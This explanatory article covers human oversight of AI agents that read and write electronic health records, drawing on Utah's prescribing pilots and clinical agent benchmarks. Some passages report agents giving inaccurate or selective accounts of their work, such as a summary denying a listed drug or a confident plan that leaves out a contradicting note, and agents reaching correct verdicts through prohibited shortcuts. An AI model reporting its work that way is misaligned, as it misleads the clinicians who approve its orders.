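# Human oversight of AI agents that act on clinical records

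## What it means for an AI agent to act on a patient's record

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing which requests to send to outside systems and using the results to decide what to do next. In medicine, the most important of these systems is the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a patient's notes, results, medications and orders, and that clinicians use to place orders. An agent with access to an EHR can search years of notes, check a new drug against a patient's other medicines, write up a visit or prepare a prescription. It can make mistakes in any of these tasks, so the usual safeguard is to have a clinician approve the agent's proposals before they take effect. How well that safeguard works depends on what the agent may do without approval and on what the clinician looks at before approving.

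### Records, orders and FHIR

Part of an EHR is structured data. A laboratory result has a code for the test, a value, a unit and a time, and each entry in the medication list has a drug, a dose and a schedule. The rest is free text, such as admission notes, specialists' letters, discharge summaries and messages from patients. Ordinary software handles structured data well, since comparing a number with a threshold takes one line of code, but it handles free text badly. Much of the appeal of language models to hospitals is that they can process this text.

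Order entry is the part of the EHR that clinicians use to direct a patient's care. A doctor who wants to give potassium selects the drug, dose, route and timing. The software checks the order, typically for allergies, duplicates and interactions, and displays any warnings. The order takes effect only when the doctor signs it. It then appears in the pharmacist's queue and, later, on the nurse's list of medicines to give. A pharmacist or nurse may still stop a bad order, but both start by assuming that a prescriber meant it.

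Programs usually reach the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for reading from and writing to health records. FHIR divides the record into "resources" of different types. For example, a laboratory result is an Observation and a drug order is a MedicationRequest. To read, a program sends a GET request, the same kind a browser sends to fetch a page, specifying the type of resource and some conditions. It might request a patient's Observations with the code for serum potassium, newest first. The server returns the matching entries without changing the clinical content of the record. To write, the program sends a POST request containing a new resource. If the server accepts the resource, it stores it and returns an identifier. Because reading and writing use different requests, hospitals and vendors can decide separately what an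 agent may read and what it may create, and they commonly let agents read much more than they can create.

A newer standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside data and tools, but it does not widen what the EHR permits. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) describes a conference session where Brendan Keeler of HTD Health argued that MCP inherits whatever limits the EHR puts on its functions. He also said software that operates the screens as a human user would can sometimes reach more of a workflow than any official interface. An executive of Epic, a large American EHR vendor, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run where they exist.

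### One task, step by step

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to check a patient's latest potassium result and report back. If the result is below 3.5 millimoles per litre, roughly the bottom of the normal range, the agent must also prepare a potassium replacement order under the hospital's protocol before reporting.

The model starts with a text that contains the instruction and a description of the tools it may use. It produces a tool call, which is a single request to an outside system, in this case a GET request for potassium results. The surrounding software sends the request and adds the response to the model's text: 3.1, drawn at 06:10 today. Because 3.1 is below 3.5, the model continues. The protocol also requires a recent kidney test, because failing kidneys clear potassium slowly, which can make a normal dose dangerous. The model makes a second GET request and reads that result.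 It then produces a POST request for a MedicationRequest with the drug, the protocol's dose, and the status "draft". The server returns an identifier. Finally, the model writes a message to the clinician: "Potassium 3.1 this morning, kidney function normal, replacement order ready to sign."

The trace is the full sequence of calls, responses and final answer. The final answer is the last item in the trace, and the model generates it like any other text. A clinician who reads only the final answer sees the agent's account of its work but none of the underlying results.

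An older kind of decision support follows a fixed rule, such as firing an alert at every potassium below 3.5. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) distinguish agents by their ability to plan a sequence of steps, act through tools, check the outcome and keep context over time. For example, an agent asked to optimize a patient's anticoagulation would retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule, work that otherwise takes several systems or a person. Dinc and Ardic use the word "agent" only for systems that need a clinician's explicit consent for high-impact decisions.

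That is sensible as a recommendation but could mislead as a description, because nothing in the loop itself requires a person. With the necessary permission, the agent in the potassium example could send its order with the status "active" instead of "draft", and every other step would stay the same. In a later review, Ardic (2026) is more exact, treating human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, separate from the agent's intrinsic capabilities.

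### What happens if nobody looks

Agents' outputs differ most in what follows when no clinician pays attention to them.

A summary of the chart can affect the patient only if someone reads it and relies on it. The danger is that a reader will trust a summary that is wrong or leaves out something relevant.

Someone has to sign or send a drafted note or message. If no one opens it, the visit goes undocumented or the patient gets no reply. If a clinician signs it without reading it, the text becomes part of the record, and later readers have little reason to doubt it.

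A staged order is one that an agent prepares but that takes effect only when a clinician signs it. This is the safe design in the potassium example, but the patient with a result of 3.1 gets no potassium until a clinician opens the queue and signs the order. If the clinician signs the order without reading it, it still goes to the pharmacy.

An action the agent executes takes effect without any further step by a person. If the action is a mistake, somebody has to notice it and reverse it. Reversing it is easy for a rescheduled appointment but impossible for a dose the patient has already swallowed.

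Drafts and staged orders can thus fail either because no clinician responds to them or because a clinician approves them without reading them. The signature requirement blocks the action in the first case but not in the second, where the record will still show an approved order.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by what they are allowed to do. The lowest level is general explanation without personal advice, followed by extracting and combining data from records, then making recommendations for a particular patient. At the top level, agents plan, use tools and queue actions for explicit review. For example, an agent might gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for sign-off. The scale has no level for actions that nobody approves first, which some agreements signed since then allow.

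### Where the human stands

A person can accept, change or refuse each proposed action at an approval step before it takes effect. A person can instead review actions afterwards. Or people can decide only which drugs and patients the agent may handle and when it must stop, and leave individual cases to the agent.

Utah has written all of these positions into contracts. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can together temporarily relax a state rule for one company's product. The state described its agreement with the company Doctronic as the first in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Agreements with other companies followed.

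The terms for one of them, Legion Health, which also handles refills, call for physician review to decrease in stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI must agree with the physician in more than 98 percent of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterward, and agreement must exceed 99 percent. After that, they check random monthly samples. The only limits on a refill outside the sample are the list of permitted drugs and the requirement that the system hand the patient to a clinician in cases such as suicidality, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or a request for a human.

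A physician's name appears on the prescription at every stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A pharmacist therefore cannot tell from the name whether a doctor considered this patient's request or only wrote the rules under which the software granted it.

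Later review also delays correction. A weekly check may find a wrongly chosen acne cream after several days of use, which is tolerable, but the same delay would not be for intravenous potassium. Similarly, when Utah's office selects pilots, it is less willing to test as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. It has so far kept controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients out of the prescribing pilots.

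### Deployment in late 2026

At the start of 2026, the AI agents that acted without anyone clicking did mostly administrative work. Executives told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review that Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system, had an agent that had sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months and others that cancelled, rescheduled and confirmed appointments. An executive at Northwestern Medicine said high-stakes clinical use was "in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

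Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, said in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that AI there could prebuild an order but a clinician had to click "accept". UCHealth's autonomous administrative agents had no access to ordering. Zane said AI's role was limited by regulation, liability and culture, "not by what the models can already do", and he expected agents to earn autonomy after a trial period in the background.

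Since then, reading and drafting have spread much faster than acting. In August Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first health system to use Epic's Ergo Visit. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that it compiles and summarizes patient information for outpatient clinicians. Epic says Art Insights, another of its AI functions, was being used more than 16 million times a month in February, but the consultancy Galen Growth, which repeats the figure, warns that nobody has audited it. Oracle, a rival vendor, advertises agents that summarize charts and draft notes and orders. It has extended its clinical agent to hospital nurses, with summaries and charting by voice, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*. In September OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*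 (2026) announced a connection to Epic that lets care teams review authorized patient information.

None of these announcements describes an order that takes effect without a clinician's signature. The uses reported by ordinary hospitals are simpler still. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) surveyed one city's health systems in December, and their leaders talked about note-taking in the exam room, sepsis prediction, forecasts of patient numbers and insurance checks.

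Even so, agents are gaining more technical routes for acting. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's own agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its record in 2027, but Deans noted that the executive who announced this did not specify which clinical functions they would reach. It remains unclear whether an outside agent will be able to stage or sign an order in Epic.

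Some systems already take limited actions in patients' care on their own. Luma Health (2026) sells agents that call or text patients to prepare them for a colonoscopy, following the hospital's protocol and passing clinical questions to nurses. The agents work at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and at Mile Bluff Medical Center, where the company says half the patients completed their preparation without a phone call from staff. These calls and texts are executed actions, since no nurse approves each one, but they are not clinical orders.

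Prescriptions in Utah come closest to crossing that line. Doctronic's system checks an existing prescription, questions the patient and recommends a refill or asks for more information. After about three months of operation, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. That was still the rule in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report that also gives the pilot's early figures. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Without the approval step, the system would also have sent the 9 percent they did not agree with. The number of cases was small, and Doctronic, in its own analyses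 for the state, rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

Nolla Health, whose app began treating acne in Utah on 5 October, is a stronger candidate than Doctronic for an AI that prescribes without a physician's prior approval. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, weighs the medical history and chooses among eight topical medicines, so it starts treatment, whereas Doctronic only continues it. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the software prescribes without prior approval and a physician reviews its prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least a tenth of them monthly. Utah has therefore authorized prescribing without prior approval, but neither HealthDay's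 report of early November nor the state's published answers mentions a pilot that has reached that stage.

These companies also work outside the hospital. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how August AI, for instance, checks refill requests against data from Surescripts, a network that carries prescriptions between prescribers and pharmacies. This separation from hospitals may not last. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have both joined the state's programme, though their pilots are still to come.

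The American Medical Association now supports the idea that an agent should earn its independence. Its non-binding framework of October 2026 holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as quoted by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Such evidence is still limited. Ardic reviewed the field a month later and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

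## Where agents go wrong in clinical tasks

A clinician who has to approve an agent's orders needs to know which kinds of mistakes to look for. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers load de-identified patient data onto a test server, set an agent a task and grade the outcome. These tests can show which mistakes agents make and how models compare, but they cannot give an error rate for a working hospital, where the mix of tasks is different and staff may intervene.

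### From the search to the summary

An agent has to find the relevant data, interpret it, choose and carry out the right action, and report what it did. It can fail at any of these stages.

Finding data is hard because hospitals fill in FHIR in different ways. A drug order, stored as a MedicationRequest, may contain the drug's name or only link to a separate resource that holds it. An agent that checks only one of these places can miss a patient's furosemide, a diuretic, and conclude that she isn't taking it. FHIR-AgentBench tests this kind of search with 2,931 questions about real hospital records. Earlier agents picked the wrong type of resource or failed to follow a link, and the best answered about half the questions correctly. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, raised the share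 to 77 percent by training a small model through repeated practice. Some of what the model learned was specific to how one server stored its data, so an agent might need similar training at each new hospital.

An agent can retrieve the right data and still misinterpret it. A rise in creatinine of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre, for example, is a standard sign of acute kidney injury, but not in patients on long-term dialysis, because their creatinine level no longer reflects how well their own kidneys work. An agent that applies the standard rule to these patients can report an injury without evidence for it.

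An agent may correctly identify what the patient needs and still get the order wrong. Suppose the protocol calls for 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 that the result falls below 3.5. A patient at 3.1 should get 40. An agent that orders 10 has read the result correctly and chosen the right drug, but the patient gets a quarter of the dose. An agent may also write in its note that the patient needs potassium but never create the order.

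The agent's report to the clinician can also be wrong. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a common type of acid-reducing drug, although the chart listed the proton pump inhibitor pantoprazole. A clinician who trusted that statement might prescribe a second drug of the same type.

### PhysicianBench

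Liu and colleagues at Stanford published PhysicianBench in May 2026. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a specialist reads a patient's chart and answers a primary care doctor's question. The team started with 185 cases and kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several sources of data. The tasks span 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians checked the instructions, the reasoning and the grading. The records are real, with dates shifted, values changed and notes rewritten for privacy.

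For each task, the agent gets an instruction and 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create orders, appointments or messages, and one saves a file. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

The benchmark has 670 checkpoints, and a task passes only if all of its checkpoints pass. If the agent had to place an order, a program searches the server for a new order with the right drug, dose and frequency. If the answer is a definite value in the agent's text, such as a stroke-risk score, a language model extracts it and a program compares it with the value calculated from the record. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's work is correct, grades most of the reasoning and the written notes against a detailed rubric. One wrong verdict from the judge can therefore fail a whole task.

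The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46 percent of tasks on a single attempt and 28 percent on all three attempts. The table gives the May 2026 scores for seven of the twelve models. Its last four columns show how each model's failed checkpoints divide among the stages.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Finding data | Reasoning | Placing actions | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
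| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 10.0% | 42.5% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 14.2% | 48.3% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 10.3% | 46.1% | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% | 11.8% | 50.2% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 12.4% | 58.3% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 13.6% | 54.4% | 18.7% | 13.4% |

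Newer models have since replaced most of these. In November 2026 the InclusionMed Collaboration ran PhysicianBench once on each of 22 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, with 49.1 out of 100, on an index that averages the PhysicianBench results with those of four other benchmarks. Because the index includes those other tests, this score is not comparable to GPT-5.5's 46 percent. Treatment seems to have remained a weakness. Among the top ten models on the index, median PhysicianBench scores were lower for planning and carrying out treatment than for assessment and diagnosis. Treatment planning was also GPT-5.5's hardest type of task in May, at 41 percent.

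### What the failures consist of

Across the twelve models, reasoning accounted for 50 percent of failed checkpoints on average, placing actions for 19 percent, documentation for 18 percent and finding data for 12 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. They may be right, but each kind's share of failures depends on how many checkpoints of that kind there are, as well as how often agents fail them. Their project page lists all six checkpoints for one task, about a patient with adrenal insufficiency, and three of them test reasoning. If the other tasks are similar, reasoning would account for about half the failures even if agents failed every kind of checkpoint equally often.

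The comparison of individual failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is more useful to a reviewer. Both models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. Their reasoning failures were mostly omissions, where the agent was on the right track but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A task can fail without the agent placing a dangerous order, so GPT-5.5's score does not mean that it would have harmed the other 54 percent of patients.

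In most of both models' failures to act, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. An approval step gives little protection here, because there is no order to review. To catch the error, the clinician would have to compare the note with the queue and notice that the order was missing.

The adrenal task shows how errors at several stages can combine in one run. The patient, a 69-year-old woman on hydrocortisone for adrenal insufficiency, had written to her clinic about fatigue and unstable blood pressure. She had the secondary form, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the signal to them is too weak, in her case because of steroid eye drops and opioids. The glands still make aldosterone in this form, whereas in the primary form, Addison's disease, the glands themselves are damaged and usually make too little of both hormones, so patients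 often take fludrocortisone to replace the aldosterone.

The patient's problem list said only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified". The type was recorded in a free-text note of a telephone call. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the note and, in its next message, called it "very informative". It then wrote a management plan for Addison's disease, based on sodium and potassium values near the edge of normal and a high level of renin, a hormone that rises when the body lacks aldosterone. But the same laboratory results showed an aldosterone level of 37 nanograms per decilitre, and Addison's disease normally causes a low level.

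The plan was to start fludrocortisone, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium, in a patient whose blood pressure had already reached 164/86. It also included a cardiology referral, but the agent never created one. The agent made 44 tool calls and passed two of the six checkpoints.

A busy clinician would have found the closing summary hard to fault. It called the missing fludrocortisone a "critical gap" and supported the diagnosis with three real laboratory values, but it did not mention the telephone note.

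### The submitted order and the resulting record

The adrenal run used a live test server, so the graders could check for the referral afterwards. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the same Stanford researchers, has a different design, with 300 short tasks about 100 patients, written by two internal medicine physicians. Half only require looking up information, such as the latest magnesium result. The others, including the potassium protocol described above, involve recording data or placing an order. The agent has at most eight rounds to finish each task.

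In January 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70 percent of the tasks. It completed 85 percent of those that only required reading the record and 54 percent of those that required writing to it. Some failures were due to formatting rather than medicine. One model answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" and failed because the grader accepted only the number.

Jiang and colleagues never carried out the agents' orders, because they wanted to avoid restarting the test server for every task, which took about 90 seconds each time. When an agent submitted an order, the software checked only that the text was in a readable format and then returned a success message. The contents were later checked against grading rules.

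This shows whether the agent composed the right order, but not whether the record system would have accepted it. The record also never changes, so an agent that searched for its order afterwards to confirm it had gone through would have found nothing. PhysicianBench gives each task its own server, stores what the agent creates and inspects the record at the end. Even so, checking that the expected order exists would not by itself reveal a second, unwanted order.

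Scores on MedAgentBench have risen without any change to the underlying model. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of the agent that added calculation tools and a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a library of general lessons from earlier runs to a model small enough for a hospital to run locally, and the model's success rate rose by 22.67 percentage points. Much of the original difficulty must therefore have been with the interface and the procedures. However, the lessons came from the same simulator as the test, and a real hospital's system would have its own quirks.

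The software around the model matters on longer tasks too. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents on PhysicianBench and two other benchmarks, with and without added software that keeps track of the task, checks actions and helps the agent recover from errors. Pass@3 improved in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. By its usual definition, Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. That is a generous standard for medicine, because a hospital would not normally run an agent three times, and if it did, someone would have to know which attempt was right.

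### Right answers reached the wrong way

An agent can also give the right answer for a bad reason. A clinician who checks only the answer will approve it, and the same reasoning may fail on the next patient. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), released in August, measures how often this happens. Its 750 cases, built from real hospital records, ask about care that has already happened and don't involve placing orders.

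In one scenario, an agent must determine whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to establish the patient's usual creatinine, find every value in the window, and use the time of the scan rather than the time a doctor ordered it. The agent can answer yes or no, or report that the record lacks the necessary data or that the data are present but medically ambiguous. The correct answer for the dialysis patient mentioned earlier is "medically ambiguous."

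The 16 systems tested gave the correct verdict in 65.3 to 76.1 percent of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped counting correct verdicts that an agent had reached through a shortcut the scenario prohibits, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. For the system with the largest drop, about one correct verdict in five had involved a prohibited shortcut. Every system also erred more often by giving a definite answer when it should have deferred than by deferring when a definite answer was available.

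The reference verdicts deserve some caution because AI systems decided most of them. Three systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each of the 750 cases with access to the full criteria. All three agreed on 556 cases, and the majority verdict stood in the 183 where only two agreed. Clinicians directly decided only the 11 cases with three different verdicts. A board of clinicians also reviewed a sample blind to calibrate the method, but if the three systems share a misreading, the benchmark will still count it as correct.

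Grading the process also has to allow for more than one good sequence of steps. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), built from real general-practice visits, the agent chooses each examination or test based on the findings so far, with no single prescribed order.

### The same task three times

A language model can produce different output each time it runs on the same input, so an agent that handles a case correctly once may mishandle an identical case later. PhysicianBench ran every model three times on each of 100 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 139 of its 300 runs. The 28 tasks it completed every time account for 84 of those successes. The other 55 must come from tasks it completed only once or twice, so it both succeeded and failed on between 28 and 55 tasks, even though the instruction and record were the same each time.

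If a hospital tests an agent on each case only once before using it, the agent will pass some cases that it would fail on a second attempt. InclusionMed's single runs of newer models cannot show whether those models have become more consistent, and Jiang and colleagues left repeated runs to future work.

All these scores record only whether a run passed or failed, so they are a poor measure of how much the orders vary between runs. An agent might fail twice by prescribing different drugs, or by prescribing a drug once and nothing the next time. It might also pass twice with different doses that the grader accepts. A clinician who approves orders would benefit from knowing how often an agent would propose different treatment if given the same patient twice.

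### Why 27 steps are harder than one

A common explanation for poor results on long tasks is that small risks of error add up over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. A 27-step task would succeed about 76 percent of the time if each step were 99 percent reliable, and about 44 percent of the time if each were 97 percent reliable, which is close to GPT-5.5's actual score. To complete 90 percent of such tasks, an agent would need to get about 99.6 percent of its steps right.

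The calculation is a useful warning about impressive step-by-step figures, but steps are not independent, so the true result can be better or worse than the formula predicts.

An agent can complete more tasks without error than its average reliability per step suggests, because errors cluster. If an agent performs 100 tasks of 27 steps each and gets 3 percent of the 2,700 steps wrong, it makes 81 errors. Scattered at random, those errors would leave about 44 tasks error-free. But in the adrenal case, one wrong diagnosis led to errors in the assessment, the treatment plan and the final summary. If errors always came in such groups of three, there would be only 27 groups, and about 76 tasks would be error-free at the same average reliability per step.

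Results in the repeated runs also clustered, this time by task. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 46 percent, so if every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 10 percent of tasks. It did so on 28 percent, which means it was reliable on some tasks but not on others.

An agent can also recover from a mistake, for instance by repeating a search that came back empty, so extra steps can lower the risk of failure. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task and did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 25. Liu and colleagues think GPT-5.5's longer searches of the record help explain its better results.

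Agents can do worse on long tasks than their single-step success rate predicts when that rate comes from short, simple tasks. On MedAgentBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed every one-step task, 82 percent of those with two steps and 23 percent of those with three or more. Its perfect score on one-step tasks would predict no decline. The longer tasks must have contained harder steps, such as working out a dose from a result the agent had just retrieved. Length alone does not explain the pattern, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the longest tasks (63 percent) than on those with two steps (46 percent).

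The formula also counts only the steps an agent takes. An agent can make 27 calls without error and still fail the patient by omitting the 28th, which would have created the order.

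## Unreliable tools: drug-interaction checkers, failed calls and uncertain writes

An agent gets all its information about a patient from other software, so it can choose sensible steps and still go wrong. A drug-interaction checker may find no conflict because the drug list it received was incomplete. A server may return another patient's results, or the connection may drop just after the agent submits an order.

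### What a drug-interaction checker takes in and returns

A drug-interaction checker looks up a patient's medicines in a database of combinations known to cause harm. It identifies each drug by a code, because one drug may have many brand names. The simplest checkers use only the list of medicines. More complete medication-safety software also uses allergies, doses and kidney function, so it can warn about penicillin for an allergic patient or a dose too high for failing kidneys.

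The checker returns each conflicting pair with a severity grade. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, describe the grades used by UpToDate, a medical reference service. Grade B calls for no action, C for monitoring, D for considering a change of treatment and X for avoiding the combination. If the checker finds no conflict, it returns an empty result. That result covers only the codes the checker received, and a medicine can be missing from them for several reasons.

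A drug-interaction checker can miss an interaction if it searches only recent prescriptions. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app for rural clinics in Bangladesh that compares a new prescription with earlier ones. In tests, the app flagged the acid-reducing drug omeprazole if the patient had received the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel 30 days earlier, but not 40. A patient with a three-month supply of clopidogrel would still be taking it on day 40.

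Tools may also fail to match names and codes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* that a brand name or an inconsistent code can stop their software from finding a drug in its database. The software then displays an alert and leaves the drug to a pharmacist. Patients' own words are even harder to match. The pharmacy agent in *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) relied on a table that listed "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", a phrase that someone with Crohn's disease is unlikely to use.

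Sometimes the service is unavailable. The US National Library of Medicine ended the drug-interaction feature of its RxNav service in January 2024, and its remaining drug-name interfaces return an error to programs that send too many requests. If the software around an agent turns such an error into an empty list, the agent cannot tell a failed check from one that found nothing.

### A missed warfarin prescription

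In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation takes warfarin to prevent clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, so her doctors monitor its effect with the INR, a blood test of how slowly her blood clots. A clinic at another hospital manages the warfarin, which appears in her record only in a letter from that clinic. She now has a urinary infection, and her doctor asks an agent to prepare an antibiotic prescription. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common choice, but it slows the breakdown of warfarin and can raise the INR to a dangerous level within days.

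The agent sends a GET request for her active prescriptions. The server returns two, amlodipine for blood pressure and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The agent then looks up her allergies and kidney function and finds no problem with either. It sends the checker the codes for amlodipine, levothyroxine and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and the checker returns an empty list. The agent creates a staged order and writes: "No interactions with current medications. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole ready to sign."

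Every tool call succeeded and returned a correct response to the request. The mistake was treating the active prescriptions in one system as a complete list of what the patient takes. Several people and programs had a chance to catch it.

| Point | What went wrong | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The letter arrives | Staff file it without adding warfarin to the medication list | Medication reconciliation, in which a clinician compares the lists from all sources |
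| Search for medicines | The agent requests only active prescriptions | A search of notes, pharmacy supply data and medicines the patient reports taking |
| Review of the record | The agent does not ask why a patient with atrial fibrillation has no drug to prevent clots | A comparison of her diagnoses and any INR results with the medication list |
| Interaction check | The checker returns an empty list | A reply that names the drugs compared and the source of the list |
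| Final message | The agent writes "current medications" | A statement that it checked two local prescriptions and no outside notes |
| Approval step | The doctor signs on the strength of the message | Opening the letter, or asking the patient about blood thinners |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacist works from the same incomplete list | The pharmacy's own supply history, if it also dispenses her warfarin |
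| First days of treatment | Nobody orders an INR | An INR test soon after the first dose |

Clinicians often override drug alerts, but here they don't receive one. Everyone who handles the order after the interaction check sees an order that appears to have passed.

For a patient who takes no warfarin, the same narrow search would give the right answer by luck. In a similar example from *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), an agent had to say whether a chart contained a haemoglobin result from the latest follow-up visit. The chart had an entry for the test but no value. The agent correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient, although it had never limited its search to that visit.

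Some medicines are not in the chart. *Worse Together* (2026) includes an invented patient whose chart lists warfarin. An emergency dentist gave him metronidazole, an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, the night before, but the chart does not list it. An agent can find out only by calling him and asking about his medicines.

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested models on questions about over-the-counter medicines. Giving the models the official drug facts often made them more accurate overall but worse at recognizing when a question lacked necessary information.

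Clearer replies from tools might help more. In the simulated record system of *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), the reply to a valid request shows whether someone has already completed the action, whether it is waiting for an earlier step, or whether the record has no outcome for it. A drug checker could likewise give separate replies for "no interaction among these three drugs", "drug not recognized" and "service unavailable". Chatrath and colleagues apply the same principle to answers about medication reconciliation. If the home or discharge list is missing, the correct answer is that data are lacking, not that the lists agree.

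### Language models as medication checkers

A language model could review the medicines itself, since it can read clinic letters, which an ordinary checker cannot. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested models on 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties. Each case had a clinical note and a list of orders, and together the cases contained 91 prescribing errors adapted from reports by pharmacists in Singapore. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A response counted as correct only if it identified the order and the problem and recommended a suitable action.

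Pharmacists working alone handled 46 percent of the errors correctly, and pharmacists with the model handled 61 percent. The model alone had scored 51 percent when Ong and colleagues were choosing among candidate models. The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although Liu, Ding and colleagues, among others, later cited the trial as showing a significant advantage for the combination. For errors that could cause serious harm, the combination caught 66 percent and the model alone caught 52 percent. But pharmacists caught fewer wrong doses with the model (43 percent) than without it (52 percent).

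The effect was larger in a Shanghai study by Liu and colleagues, which used 213 real outpatient prescriptions and two junior pharmacists. The pharmacists classified 82.6 percent of prescriptions correctly on their own and 97.2 percent with help from Qwen3-14B, a small local model that received text from the drugs' package inserts. The model alone classified 93 percent correctly. It flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 of the 151 appropriate ones, a false alarm rate of about 10 percent. The pharmacists dismissed ten of those false alarms but accepted the other five.

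These figures don't show how well the model handles drug interactions, because none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant one. The package inserts reduced the number of prescriptions with false statements from 42 to 10, but eight of those 10 involved drug interactions. The model also received each prescription without a record of the patient's earlier medicines, so it would have missed the warfarin too.

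Ceylan and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, asking it to report only serious drug interactions (grade D or X). It produced 726 alerts. UpToDate gave grade D or X to 80 of the drug pairs it flagged and listed no interaction for 349. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since UpToDate can be wrong, but a clinician would have had to read about nine alerts to find one that UpToDate rated serious.

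Ceylan and colleagues calculated that study's headline sensitivity, 69.8 percent, from 84 patients for whom both systems had raised a serious alert. It reflects only whether the two systems agreed on D or X, not the share of interactions that ChatGPT-5 found. The number of patients is also puzzling, because the study reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is impossible if 84 of 101 patients had at least one.

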